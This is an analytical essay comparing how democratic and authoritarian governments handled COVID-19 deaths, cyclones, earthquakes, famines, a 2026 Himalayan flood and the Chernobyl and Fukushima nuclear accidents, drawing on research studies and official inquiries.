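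Annaka (2021), in *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases*, measured transparency by how much economic and social data each of 108 governments had supplied to the World Bank before the pandemic. Moving from a quarter to three quarters of the way up the transparency ranking was associated with 36% more reported deaths. Once he accounted for transparency and other differences, democracies no longer reported significantly more deaths than autocracies. Accounting for the share of people over 65 could also remove most of the difference, because democracies have older populations. Some of the autocracies' advantage in reported deaths was therefore probably real, but due to their younger populations.

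*Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* finds a larger democratic advantage. Across 80 countries in 2020, each extra point on a ten-point democracy index was associated with 222 fewer excess deaths per million people, compared with an average of 923. But only ten of the 80 countries were authoritarian, because many autocracies do not publish the death records needed. The index also includes how well a government functions, so the result partly reflects state capacity. Other researchers using estimated excess deaths for 2020 still find that authoritarian countries did better, which makes a large democratic advantage doubtful.

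The estimates behind Knutsen and Kolvani's comparison have a similar weakness. For countries without death records, *The Economist* used a statistical model with 121 indicators, including measures of democracy. The relationship that Knutsen and Kolvani found may therefore come partly from how the model was built. The evidence that autocracies undercounted deaths is much stronger than the evidence that they had more deaths.

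All four studies also end before China's exit from zero-COVID. They either include the two years in which China had very few deaths or leave China out, and none covers the winter in which more than a million people probably died there. A comparison that ran to early 2023 would be less favourable to autocracies, especially if it weighted countries by population, because China has about a sixth of the world's people.

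## The Myanmar cyclone and the Sichuan earthquake of 2008

Responses to cyclones and earthquakes are easier to time than responses to epidemics, because the hour when the disaster struck is known. In May 2008, two authoritarian states suffered such disasters. Cyclone Nargis hit Myanmar on 2 May, and an earthquake hit the Chinese province of Sichuan on 12 May. China's premier reached Sichuan less than five hours after the earthquake. The head of Myanmar's military junta, Than Shwe, took 16 days to visit survivors and 21 to agree to let foreign relief workers in freely.

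### Twenty-one days in Myanmar

India's meteorological department tracked Cyclone Nargis across the Bay of Bengal and told Myanmar's authorities at least 48 hours before landfall where the storm would hit and how strong it would be. State media carried forecasts that gave little idea of the danger, and the government did not evacuate the Irrawaddy delta, a flat region of rice-growing villages. Overnight, the cyclone drove a storm surge up to about four metres high across the delta. The government eventually counted 84,537 dead and 53,836 missing, about 138,000 in all.

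By 6 May, state television was reporting more than 22,000 deaths. The junta accepted foreign supplies but kept out most foreign aid workers and journalists. According to VOA's *Politics Drives Crisis Response in Asia*, it seized most of the supplies that arrived and insisted on distributing them itself. American, British and French warships waited off the coast with helicopters but left without getting permission to use them. On 23 May, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon met General Than Shwe, who agreed to admit aid workers of any nationality.

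On 10 May, eight days after the storm, the junta held a referendum on a new constitution that reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the army. It postponed the vote by two weeks only in the worst-hit areas. It then announced that 98% of voters had taken part and 92% had approved. In June the police arrested Zarganar, a comedian who had organised private deliveries to the delta and criticised the official relief effort. Courts sentenced him to 59 years in prison, later reduced to 35.

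The blocked aid probably killed far fewer people than the failure to evacuate. Most victims drowned on the first night. Aid agencies feared a second wave of deaths from hunger and disease, but a later survey by the government, the United Nations and the regional group ASEAN found no deaths on that scale. Six months earlier, Cyclone Sidr had struck Bangladesh with similar force and killed about 3,400 people, after officials and volunteers moved more than a million to safety. Bangladesh was also under an unelected government at the time, an army-backed caretaker administration.

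### Five hours in Sichuan

The earthquake struck at 2:28 p.m. with a magnitude of 7.9. The army activated its emergency plans within minutes, and Premier Wen Jiabao landed in Sichuan's capital, Chengdu, soon after 7 p.m. But landslides had blocked the roads into Wenchuan, the county at the epicentre, so the first soldiers had to walk into its main town, arriving about 33 hours after the earthquake. More than 100,000 troops eventually joined the rescue.

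China also hesitated to admit foreigners, though for days rather than weeks. It initially declined offers of rescue teams. The first team, from Japan, arrived on 16 May, after the three-day period when rescuers have the best chance of finding people alive under rubble.

Propaganda officials told newspapers not to send reporters to Sichuan. Many reporters went anyway, and the authorities dropped the order. State television broadcast live from the ruins, and foreign journalists worked with unusual freedom. But within weeks the government was banning stories about corruption and badly built schools, VOA reported. Parents had noticed that schools collapsed while buildings beside them stayed up. A year later, officials put the number of pupils dead or missing at 5,335, out of about 87,000 dead and missing overall.

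The state punished people who investigated the schools. Huang Qi, who published parents' complaints on his website, received three years in prison for possessing state secrets. Tan Zuoren, who was compiling a list of the dead children, received five years for inciting subversion. The verdict cited his writings on the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. When the artist Ai Weiwei went to Chengdu to testify for Tan, police beat him.

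Yet the government corrected its building rules quickly. On 30 July 2008, 79 days after the earthquake, it issued a national standard that required stronger protection for new schools. It could therefore fix a technical mistake without tolerating questions about who had made it. But local officials and builders had broken the old rules, and people like Tan were the most likely to expose them if they broke the new ones.

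### Why one regime was fast and the other slow

State capacity explains part of the difference. China had a large professional army, transport aircraft and a civil service that reached every county, while Myanmar's state was poor and had few working helicopters. But this can't explain why the junta turned down other countries' helicopters, since a weak government that wants to save its people has more reason than a strong one to ask for help. The referendum also showed that the junta could organise a nationwide operation within days when its own future depended on it.

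The political scientist Wooyeal Paik explains the refusal of foreign aid by weighing the risk that aid poses to an authoritarian regime against the regime's need for it. The risk depends on the type of regime, unrest at home and pressure from abroad. The need depends on how the regime justifies its rule, since one that relies on its economic performance loses more by failing in a disaster.

Myanmar's generals faced a high risk. In September 2007 they had violently suppressed mass protests led by Buddhist monks. The countries with warships off the delta had imposed sanctions on the junta, and France's foreign minister proposed that the United Nations authorise aid deliveries without the junta's consent. China's leaders were more secure and had more to gain. They were about to host the Olympic Games and had drawn bad publicity over their response to protests in Tibet, as Time also noted. A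 Chinese relief expert told Paik that the party came to see that it gained more than it lost by opening the disaster area.

China's own history supports this explanation. After the Tangshan earthquake of 1976, which killed at least 240,000 people, the same party refused all foreign help. Myanmar's army also behaved differently later. When an earthquake struck near Mandalay in March 2025, the head of a new junta appealed for foreign aid the same day, and rescuers from China, a friendly power, arrived the next day. Each country had the same type of regime both times, so regime type can't explain the change. These cases fit well with Sah's argument that centralised states produce both the best and the worst performances.

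Quiroz Flores and Smith (2012), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, suggest why an autocrat may worry more about the threat from a disaster's survivors than about the deaths it causes. They start from selectorate theory, which explains policy by the size of the group whose support a leader needs to stay in power. A general who depends on a few hundred officers can keep them loyal with privileges, but a prime minister who needs millions of votes can't reward each voter individually, so she has to provide things that benefit everyone, such as storm warnings.

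They then examined how disasters affected protests and leaders' time in office. In democracies, disasters alone made little difference, but high death tolls brought more protest and shortened leaders' tenure. In autocracies, disasters themselves brought protests and shortened leaders' tenure, while the number of deaths hardly mattered. One likely reason is that disasters gather angry people in camps, where they can organise. For an autocrat, controlling relief may do more to protect his position than speeding it up.

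### Hurricane Katrina

The United States, a democracy, had been slow to evacuate New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina three years earlier. Forecasters predicted about 56 hours before landfall that the storm would hit the area, but the city's mayor, Ray Nagin, did not order everyone to leave until the morning of 28 August 2005, about 20 hours before landfall. Over a million people left the region, but perhaps 100,000 stayed in the city, many because they had no car.

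The next morning, the levees protecting the city began to fail. A federal emergency official saw one of the breaches from a helicopter that afternoon, but the Department of Homeland Security reported in the evening that the levees had held. The White House did not get confirmation until 30 August. No one had censored the news, but it still took about a day to pass through the chain of officials.

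Divided authority then delayed the decision to send troops. President George W. Bush wanted Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, to accept a joint command over the National Guard, and she refused. On 3 September, five days after landfall, he sent 7,200 active-duty troops under a separate command. About 1,400 people died, according to the National Hurricane Center's revised count. The United States also made poor use of foreign help. Allies offered about $854 million, but by 2007 the government had spent only about $40 million of it on victims.

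The director of the Federal Emergency Management Agency resigned two weeks after Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. Congress held public hearings, and in October 2006 it passed a law that let the agency send supplies before a state asked for them and required its head to have experience in emergency management. That autumn, Congress also made it easier for presidents to use troops in disasters. Governors of both parties objected, and Congress repealed that change in January 2008.

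| Interval | Cyclone Nargis | Sichuan earthquake | Hurricane Katrina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 2 days before landfall | Minutes | 56 hours before landfall; about a day for the levee failures |
| Decide | 21 days to admit foreign relief workers | Under an hour to send troops | 5 days to send active-duty ground troops |
| Implement | Further weeks to reach remote villages | 33 hours to reach Wenchuan's main town | Less than a day |
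| Correct | At most 29 months to evacuate a coast before a cyclone | 79 days to tighten the standard for schools | 13 months to change the law |

The 29 months for Myanmar run to October 2010, when the junta moved tens of thousands of people before Cyclone Giri, which killed fewer than 200. The delays in the table are for different kinds of action, so they are more useful for showing where each government lost time than for ranking the three. The United States decided much faster than Myanmar and much more slowly than China. It also had two days to prepare, which China did not.

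### Deaths from disasters across countries

Three disasters can't establish the general effect of regime type. Matthew Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, compared annual deaths from disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. He estimated that raising income per head from $2,000 to $14,000 in a country of 100 million people would prevent 764 deaths a year. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. Quiroz Flores and Smith note that the result holds for several measures of institutional quality, but these include inequality and ethnic division as well as democracy.

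Earthquake deaths are easier to compare across countries, because seismologists measure an earthquake's strength independently of the damage. *Earthquake propensity and the politics of mortality prevention* (Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper, 2010) examined deaths from 1960 to 2005 and found that an earthquake of a given strength kills fewer people in countries where earthquakes are common, since governments there have more reason to enforce building codes. The response to this risk is stronger in rich countries than in poor ones, in older democracies than in young ones, and in autocracies with well-organised ruling parties than in those without.

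By this account, the difference between China and Myanmar in 2008 fits a wider pattern, since China's ruling party had a presence in every village and Myanmar was ruled by a junta. But a strong party did not protect Sichuan's schools. Strong earthquakes were rare around Wenchuan, and the building code assumed a shaking intensity there of 7 on a 12-point scale, but the intensity reached 11 in 2008.

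Persson and Povitkina (2017), in *Gimme Shelter*, used V-Dem's scores and data on institutional quality to test whether democracy's influence on how many people disasters affect depends on how well the state works. More democracy was associated with fewer people affected only where institutions were good. Where they were bad, disasters seemed to affect more people in democracies than in autocracies. A free press and competitive elections can create a demand for protection that a corrupt or incompetent administration cannot meet. Badly run democracies may also count their victims more honestly than badly run autocracies, which would explain part of the pattern.

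In the most detailed study, *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding*, Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues matched satellite maps of 2,225 floods between 2000 and 2018 with reported deaths. They adjusted for factors including the severity of each flood, the number of people exposed and local development. They then added six political measures, two each for democracy, institutional quality and armed conflict. To test the results, they fitted the models to 1,914 floods up to 2014 and predicted the deaths in later ones.

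Armed conflict was the best predictor of flood deaths. Countries with more accountable governments had fewer deaths. The effect was modest for a typical flood but larger for the deadliest ones, which suggests that accountable governments mainly keep floods from becoming catastrophes. The conflict measures and government effectiveness best predicted deaths in the later floods, ahead of both measures of democracy. Differences among the models that left out conflict were small and uncertain, because countries that score well on one measure tend to score well on the others.

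*Peace and good institutions save lives from floods* (2025), by the same researchers, estimates that flood deaths would fall by nearly half if every country matched New Zealand's democracy, institutions and peace. Because the estimate changes all three at once, not all of the reduction can be attributed to democracy. The paper also praises Bangladesh's accountable institutions for evacuating millions of people before Cyclone Amphan in 2020, but V-Dem classed Bangladesh as an electoral autocracy that year. The country's warning system had developed over decades, under both elected and military governments, so it is better evidence for the value of capacity and experience than for the value of elections.

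None of these studies measured how quickly governments responded. Most people who die in an earthquake die within minutes, so the death toll depends largely on how well buildings were constructed years before. At Sangzao Middle School in Sichuan, the headteacher had spent years reinforcing the building and rehearsing evacuations, and all of his roughly 2,300 pupils and staff survived. Across the earthquake zone, 87,000 people died despite China's fast rescue, far more than died in Hurricane Katrina, when the American response was slow. The cross-national results are therefore good evidence that well-run democracies protect people from disasters, but weak evidence that they respond sooner.

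### Famine and a free press

Famines develop over months, so a government that hears of one early can still prevent most of the deaths. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), he argues that famines are easy to prevent if a government tries, because they rarely affect more than a tenth of the population and the state can give those people food or paid work. Journalists tell the government where people are going hungry, and elections and public criticism give it a reason to act.

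His main example is India. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people under British rule, and India has had nothing comparable since independence in 1947. *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess, 2002) tested the role of the press by comparing Indian states. When food production fell by 10%, a state with median newspaper circulation distributed about 1% more public food, while a state at the 75th percentile of circulation distributed about 2.3% more.

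China's famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed between 16.5 and 45 million people in the countryside, is the most extreme example of what happens without such warnings. Local officials had competed to report record harvests during the Great Leap Forward, and the government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was about 200 million. In 1959, with people already starving, China exported more than 4 million tonnes. In Xinyang, a prefecture where perhaps a million people died, officials had the post office hold back some 12,000 letters asking for help.

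*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared, 2015) found that death rates were higher in regions that produced more grain per person, but only in the famine years. The paper attributes this pattern to the way the state collected grain. Planners set each region's quota in advance, took more from productive regions and could not adjust the quotas when the harvest fell.

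Suppose planners want to leave every villager 200 kilograms of grain. They expect region A to grow 400 kilograms per person and region B to grow 250, so they set quotas of 200 and 50. If both harvests fall by a fifth but the quotas stay the same, A grows 320 and keeps 120, while B grows 200 and keeps 150, so the more productive region has less to eat. Planners could have lowered A's quota if they had trusted local reports, but officials had strong reasons to lie. The study estimates that this inflexibility accounts for roughly a third to two fifths of the deaths.

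Better information alone would not have been enough. Peng Dehuai wrote to Mao about the Great Leap's failures on 14 July 1959, and the party purged him for his criticism. It ordered an emergency retreat from the policy only on 3 November 1960, nearly 16 months after his letter. In 1962, Mao told officials that without democracy the leadership could not know what was happening at lower levels.

Critics of Sen's claim point to democracies where people died of hunger. Droughts in the Indian states of Bihar in 1966–67 and Maharashtra in the early 1970s appear to have raised mortality, with tens of thousands of additional deaths in Maharashtra. Olivier Rubin's *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (2009) adds Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, both of which held competitive elections. Whether these were famines depends on the definition, and Sen's defenders can always say that a country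 that had a famine was not a functioning democracy. The death tolls were still far below China's.

Most autocracies avoid famine most of the time. China has had none since 1961, and war has caused many of the worst recent ones. A million people died in Ireland's famine of the 1840s despite a free press and a parliament, though few of them could vote for the government in London.

Sen raised perhaps the most important qualification. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India had nearly four million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's ordinary death rate. Every eight years, these extra deaths from ordinary poverty and disease outnumbered the deaths in China's famine. Newspapers report sudden famines but seldom chronic hunger, so the pressure Sen describes works best when a disaster is visible and new.

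### One flood in Nepal and Tibet

On 26 August 2026, the same disaster struck a democracy, Nepal, and an autocracy, China, within minutes. At 08:37, a slab of rock and glacier ice broke off Langtang Lirung, a mountain in Nepal, and became a torrent of mud and debris that crossed the Chinese border several times. Seven minutes later it destroyed the Chinese border port of Gyirong, in Tibet, then continued down into Nepal. *The Langtang Collapse* (Rauniyar, 2026) finds no sign that either government knew of the danger beforehand.

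Seismometers around the world recorded the collapse, but Nepal had no system for turning the signal into an alarm. According to *Nepal's Bhotekoshi Disaster* (Waidyanatha, 2026), the first text message went out after 38 minutes, 23 of which officials spent waiting for a phone call. The message told people to stay on high alert without saying where the danger was or what to do, and may have taken an hour to reach every phone. The last deaths occurred 77 minutes after the collapse, about 70 kilometres downstream, so a faster alarm could have saved people there. One headteacher who heard of the flood minutes before it arrived got all 900 pupils out.

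Both states acted quickly afterwards. Nepal sent more than 21,000 soldiers and police, according to ABC News' *Nepal-Tibet flood death toll tops 1,100* (2026). The next day, China evacuated 499 people from five villages because debris had dammed a river, according to Tibetan Review's *China says post-flash flood Tibetan evacuees are back home* (2026). China also warned Nepal that day how much water the new lake held and when it might burst. Rauniyar calls this the first such warning between the two countries on that river system.

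Nepal and China differed most in what they let people know. Nepal published almost daily updates and let reporters visit the damaged area. China let in only its main state media, and its police detained or fined at least ten people for posts that questioned the official account, according to ABC News' *China exerts tight grip on information after floods* (2026).

By early October, Chinese authorities had confirmed 43 deaths and Nepal more than 1,300. IANS's *Tibet-Nepal floods put China’s stark death toll gaps and rising climate risks* (2026) presents this gap as grounds for suspicion, but much of the gap comes from how each side counts the missing. In three successive Chinese announcements up to 4 September, the dead and missing totalled 562 each time, as officials moved people from one list to the other. Prokerala's *Nepal declares 3,915 missing persons dead following devastating August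 floods* (2026) reports that Nepal declared 3,915 missing people dead in December, which raised its toll to 5,366. It is therefore fairer to compare 562 with 5,366, and far more people lived along the river in Nepal. Without independent reporting from Tibet, nobody outside the government can check whether the 562 is complete.

Nepal's prime minister, Balendra Shah, answered criticism of the warnings and the rescue in Parliament within a week, according to The Kathmandu Post's *PM Shah addresses five queries over government’s handling of Bhotekoshi floods* (2026). But Nepal had also been free to discuss the danger before August, and it still had no automatic alarm when the mountain gave way. Three other major floods had come down the same valleys in the previous 14 months, and the government had finished consulting on a national early-warning plan the year before.

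## The nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima

Radiation, unlike a flood, is invisible, so in a nuclear accident a government relies for information on the plant's operator, who may be to blame. The two worst accidents at nuclear power plants were at Chernobyl in the autocratic Soviet Union in April 1986 and at Fukushima Daiichi in democratic Japan in March 2011. The Soviet government took 68 hours to tell its public about the accident, while Japan's took about five. But in both countries the nuclear industry had known for years about a dangerous weakness and had not fixed it.

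### The first three days at Chernobyl

At 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986, Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded during a safety test. The blast destroyed the reactor and left its contents burning in the open air. The plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, reported an explosion and a fire, but Moscow understood that the reactor was undamaged. Vitaly Vorotnikov, a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, wrote in *From the Diary of Vitaly I Vorotnikov* (1995) that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, received this version the same night. Later that day the first deputy energy minister, Makukhin, told the party leadership in *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS* (1986) that staff were cooling the core and that health officials saw no need for an evacuation.

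The slow response at Chernobyl was partly due to ignorance. The plant's working radiation meters could show no more than 1,000 microroentgens an hour, and the KGB, the security service, reported that figure as the level at the site. The true level was about 10,000 times higher (Geist, 2014, *Political Fallout*). But civil defence officers urged the authorities to warn people and evacuate them quickly. Geist argues that the party and the KGB feared the threat to their legitimacy more than the threat to public health.

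The first experts left Moscow at 9 a.m. on 26 April, and Boris Shcherbina, the deputy prime minister in charge of the government's commission, arrived from Siberia that night. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) show that by 27 April, about a day after the explosion, Moscow knew the accident was much worse than first reported. That morning Shcherbina ordered the evacuation of Pripyat, the plant workers' town of 45,000 people. Buses began leaving at 2 p.m., nearly 37 hours after the explosion. According to Vorotnikov's *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes* (1986), the full Politburo heard only on the morning of 29 April that the reactor was "practically destroyed".

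Moscow therefore needed about a day to recognize the scale of the accident and less than half a day to decide to evacuate Pripyat. Local officials could have saved much of that time. Vladimir Gubarev, a science journalist, told the leadership in a secret letter that the radiation in Pripyat had been clear within an hour, but that the local authorities could do nothing without orders from Moscow.

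On the morning of 28 April, instruments at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected the fallout, and Swedish officials began asking Moscow about it. At 9 p.m. Soviet television read out a statement of a few sentences. The National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), a record of the Politburo's meeting that day, contains no mention of Sweden, which usually gets the credit for forcing the announcement. Gorbachev wanted a statement quickly, and Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, said the Americans would notice the radioactive cloud anyway. The leadership might have made an announcement without the Swedish alarm, but it already expected foreigners to find out.

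The statement gave people no advice on protecting themselves. Kiev held its May Day parade on 1 May, although radiation there had begun rising sharply the day before, and Gorbachev did not address the country until 14 May. Meanwhile, children drank milk from cows that had eaten contaminated grass. Radioactive iodine from milk was the main cause of the thousands of thyroid cancers that doctors later found in people exposed as children. A prompt warning about milk could have prevented many of these cancers.

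### Buses, soldiers and a concrete shelter

Once Moscow had given the order, about 1,200 buses emptied Pripyat in around three hours. By 14 May the authorities had moved about 116,000 people from within 30 kilometres of the reactor, according to Reason's *Chernobyl Was a Communist Disaster, Not a Nuclear One* (2026). *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) reports that the army had 22,500 servicemen working on the clean-up by the end of the year, and that the air force made 18,818 flights. Workers finished a steel and concrete shelter over the ruined reactor in November, seven months after the explosion.

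The Soviet state could act on this scale partly because it could order people into danger. Clean-up workers near the plant in 1986 received an average dose of about 170 millisieverts, more than three times the American annual limit for radiation workers. At Fukushima, an estimated 167 workers received more than 100 millisieverts. On 8 May 1986 the Soviet health ministry raised the permitted exposure for the public tenfold, which made the emergency look smaller without making anyone safer. Helicopter crews dropped about 5,000 tonnes of sand, lead and other material on the reactor, but most of it seems to have missed the core.

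### The widening zones around Fukushima

At 2:46 p.m. on 11 March 2011, a very strong earthquake struck off Japan's north-east coast. The three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel stays hot long after a shutdown and still needs cooling. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the generators that powered the cooling systems.

At 4:45 p.m. the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), notified the government that the situation met the legal conditions for a nuclear emergency. Prime Minister Naoto Kan declared one at 7:03 p.m. He did not need approval from parliament or a court. Kan did not fully realise that the official response could not start without the declaration, and his advisers failed to tell him, according to *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). Japan's parliament, the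 National Diet, set up the commission. TEPCO later calculated that damage to the fuel in Reactor 1 had begun at about 6:50 p.m., shortly before the declaration.

| Order | Time | After the earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of emergency | 11 March, 7:03 p.m. | 4 hours |
| Evacuation within 3 km | 11 March, 9:23 p.m. | 7 hours |
| Evacuation within 10 km | 12 March, 5:44 a.m. | 15 hours |
| Evacuation within 20 km | 12 March, 6:25 p.m. | 28 hours |
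| Stay indoors from 20 to 30 km | 15 March, 11:00 a.m. | 92 hours |
| Evacuation of contaminated areas further out | 22 April | 42 days |

The government of Fukushima Prefecture, which had lost contact with Tokyo, issued its own evacuation order about half an hour before the national government's first. It told people within two kilometres of the plant to leave, whereas officials in Pripyat had waited for Moscow before evacuating the city.

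But the orders reached people slowly. When the government ordered the first evacuation, only 20% of residents in the town that hosted the plant knew there had been an accident. Many left with almost nothing, expecting to be away for a few days, and had to move again each time the zone grew. Kan flew to the plant on 12 March to direct the response himself, which the commission found took up the staff's time and confused the chain of command.

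Japan also had a computer system, SPEEDI, that forecast where the wind would carry radioactive material. The government released its results only on 23 March, after some people had fled into badly contaminated areas. The commission found that SPEEDI was too unreliable for drawing evacuation zones, because the accident had cut off the data it needed on how much the reactors were releasing. It therefore disagreed with the many Japanese who believed that officials had ignored forecasts that could have guided the evacuation. Even a rough forecast might still have shown people which direction to avoid. The delay after 23 March is harder to excuse, because by then officials knew that some places outside the evacuation zone were highly contaminated, and they still took a month to move the residents.

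TEPCO did not acknowledge a meltdown until May, two months after the earthquake. The commission found that the company disclosed only confirmed facts and held back whatever seemed uncertain or inconvenient. In 2016 a panel appointed by TEPCO found that the company could have declared a meltdown within about three days under the standard in its own manual, and that its president had told staff not to use the word.

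### Deaths from the evacuation

Japan's evacuation was much faster than the Soviet Union's, and it probably killed more people than the radiation did. Hospitals and nursing homes inside the 20-kilometre zone struggled to find vehicles and places that could take their patients. Sixty patients died in March 2011 from complications of the move.

By March 2020 about 2,300 people in Fukushima prefecture had died from indirect effects of the disaster, such as exhaustion, interrupted medical care and suicide, according to the International House of Japan (2026). Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, and the government has attributed one worker's death from cancer to radiation. The nuclear evacuation did not cause all of the indirect deaths, since the earthquake and tsunami also drove people from their homes. But Fukushima had more indirect deaths than Miyagi and Iwate prefectures combined, although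 the tsunami killed far more people in those two prefectures.

In a 2013 study in *PLOS ONE*, Shuhei Nomura and colleagues compared deaths at five nursing homes near the Fukushima plant before and after the accident. The death rate was 2.7 times as high afterwards, but the increase varied greatly between homes, and in one the rate did not rise. This suggests that how staff moved frail residents mattered more than whether they moved them. A healthy family can leave within an hour at little risk, while a bedridden patient may be safer indoors for several days until an ambulance and another hospital are ready.

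Officials did not know on 12 March how small the doses would be. The commission concluded that the accident could easily have become much worse, particularly at Reactors 2 and 3 and in the pool holding Reactor 4's used fuel. Ordering people out was therefore a reasonable precaution. The authorities' mistake was having no plan for the patients, even though they had held evacuation drills every year.

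### Two known dangers

The reactors at Chernobyl were RBMKs, a Soviet design with two flaws that could reinforce each other. A chain reaction depends on neutrons, and water absorbs some of them. Steam absorbs fewer, so under some conditions boiling in an RBMK raised the power, which caused more boiling.

The second flaw was in the control rods, which operators lower into the core to stop the reaction. Below its neutron-absorbing part, each rod carried a length of graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does. When operators raised a rod fully, 1.25 metres of water remained beneath the graphite. Lowering the rod replaced that water with graphite, so the power at the bottom of the core rose before the absorbing part could reduce it. On the night of the accident, operators had raised nearly all the rods. When they triggered the emergency shutdown, the descending rods probably helped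 to destroy the reactor, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Soviet engineers had discovered the rod flaw in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. They had seen a slightly weaker version of it during tests of Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors, according to a letter translated by the website Forgotten Chernobyl. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes, but made none. Many people in the industry apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. A 1975 accident at a reactor near Leningrad was an earlier warning, but Bryukhanov told the Politburo he had not known about it.

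The Japanese industry ignored a danger for longer. From 2006, TEPCO and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the Fukushima Daiichi site could cut off all power to the plant. The agency neither required protection nor told the public. It belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It once told operators that they did not need to plan for a long power failure, then asked them to write the justification. TEPCO was due to finish a review of the plant's earthquake safety in June 2009, but privately moved the deadline to January 2016 because it feared that new rules would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits.

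Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission began updating the country's evacuation guidelines in 2006, but held back because it worried that new precautions would alarm residents who had repeatedly heard that nuclear power was safe. Soviet officials had believed similar assurances. Shcherbina complained to the Politburo that everybody seemed to be influenced by the industry's claims of safety.

### Correcting the reactors and correcting the record

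The Soviet leadership learned about the design flaws within ten weeks of the Chernobyl accident. On 3 July 1986, Shcherbina told the Politburo that the operators were mainly to blame, but that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous" and their control rods could speed up the reaction. He proposed keeping more rods partly inserted, adding fixed absorbers and using richer fuel, according to the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986). Plants began making these changes and later received redesigned rods and a faster shutdown system.

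The Politburo gave the public a different account after the July meeting, blaming "gross breaches" of the rules by the plant's workers, according to *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident* in Papers Past. In August, Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the operators had committed an extremely unlikely series of violations. They conceded some weaknesses in the design, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, but did not mention the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged that flaw abroad in 1987. The same year, a court sentenced Bryukhanov and two of his engineers to ten years in a labour camp.

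In 1990 the Soviet nuclear regulator opened a new investigation under Nikolai Shteynberg. He told Nuclear Engineering International that his superior had warned him it could have serious political consequences. The IAEA's advisers used his findings when they revised their own account in November 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. They found that several of the operators' supposed violations had broken no rule. For example, no regulation had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts. They still thought the operators reckless for changing the test as they went along.

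After Chernobyl, the Soviet government fixed a technical fault while hiding who was responsible for it, as China's government did with school buildings after the Sichuan earthquake. But secrecy had helped cause the Chernobyl accident, because the operators did not know about the fault and so could not avoid triggering it.

Japan examined its failures much more openly. The Diet's commission interviewed 1,167 people and broadcast all but the first of its 19 meetings. When the regulator ignored requests for evidence of its dealings with the operators, the commission used parliament's legal powers to obtain it. In July 2012 the commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. That September a more independent regulator replaced the old one.

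| | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| Industry learns of the danger | 1983 | 2006 |
| Time without a fix before the accident | More than 2 years | About 5 years |
| First safety changes or precautionary shutdowns | Within months | About 2 months |
| Full official account of the causes in public | 6½ years | 16 months |

Japan's other reactors closed gradually. In May 2011 Kan asked the operator of Hamaoka, a plant in an earthquake zone, to stop its reactors. Elsewhere, companies shut reactors down for routine inspections and could not restart them without political approval. By May 2012 none was running. The Soviet government, by contrast, restarted Chernobyl's first reactor in October 1986. Japan's shutdown reduced the risk of another nuclear accident, but it also raised electricity prices. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that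 people heated their homes less because of the higher prices, and that this caused more deaths than the accident.

A public inquiry also does not guarantee that a government will learn. The International House of Japan's follow-up investigation, *10 year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), found that Japan had entered the COVID-19 pandemic with the same basic problems in crisis management, although a different party was in power.

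### Blaming communism, blaming Japan

In both the Soviet Union and Japan, officials who wanted more nuclear power had too much influence over its safety, and the people who understood the danger had reasons not to discuss it. Any government that relies on an operator's reports faces this problem, including one that relies on AI companies to disclose the risks of their models. Communism and Japanese culture can each explain at most one of the accidents. *Reason* blames Chernobyl on communism. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, the chairman of the Diet's commission, called Fukushima a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed obedience, insularity and a reluctance to question authority.

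Democratic governments can conceal the causes of nuclear accidents, as Britain's did in 1957. After a fire at Windscale in a reactor that made plutonium for weapons, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full inquiry report, partly because he feared it would harm nuclear cooperation with the United States. The government released it about 30 years later. But the authorities stopped the sale of milk from nearby farms within days of the fire, which Soviet officials failed to do in time after Chernobyl.

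Regime type mattered more once the accidents had begun. Fukushima's prefectural government could order an evacuation without waiting for Tokyo, and Japanese reporters could question TEPCO every day. Soviet local officials waited for instructions. Both they and the national leadership withheld information, as Chinese officials at both levels later did in Wuhan. This secrecy kept information even from Soviet officials who needed it. At the July meeting, the head of the weather service said that he had sent data to Ukraine's government on the morning of the accident. The party leader of Belarus, where much of the fallout landed, replied that his republic had received nothing.

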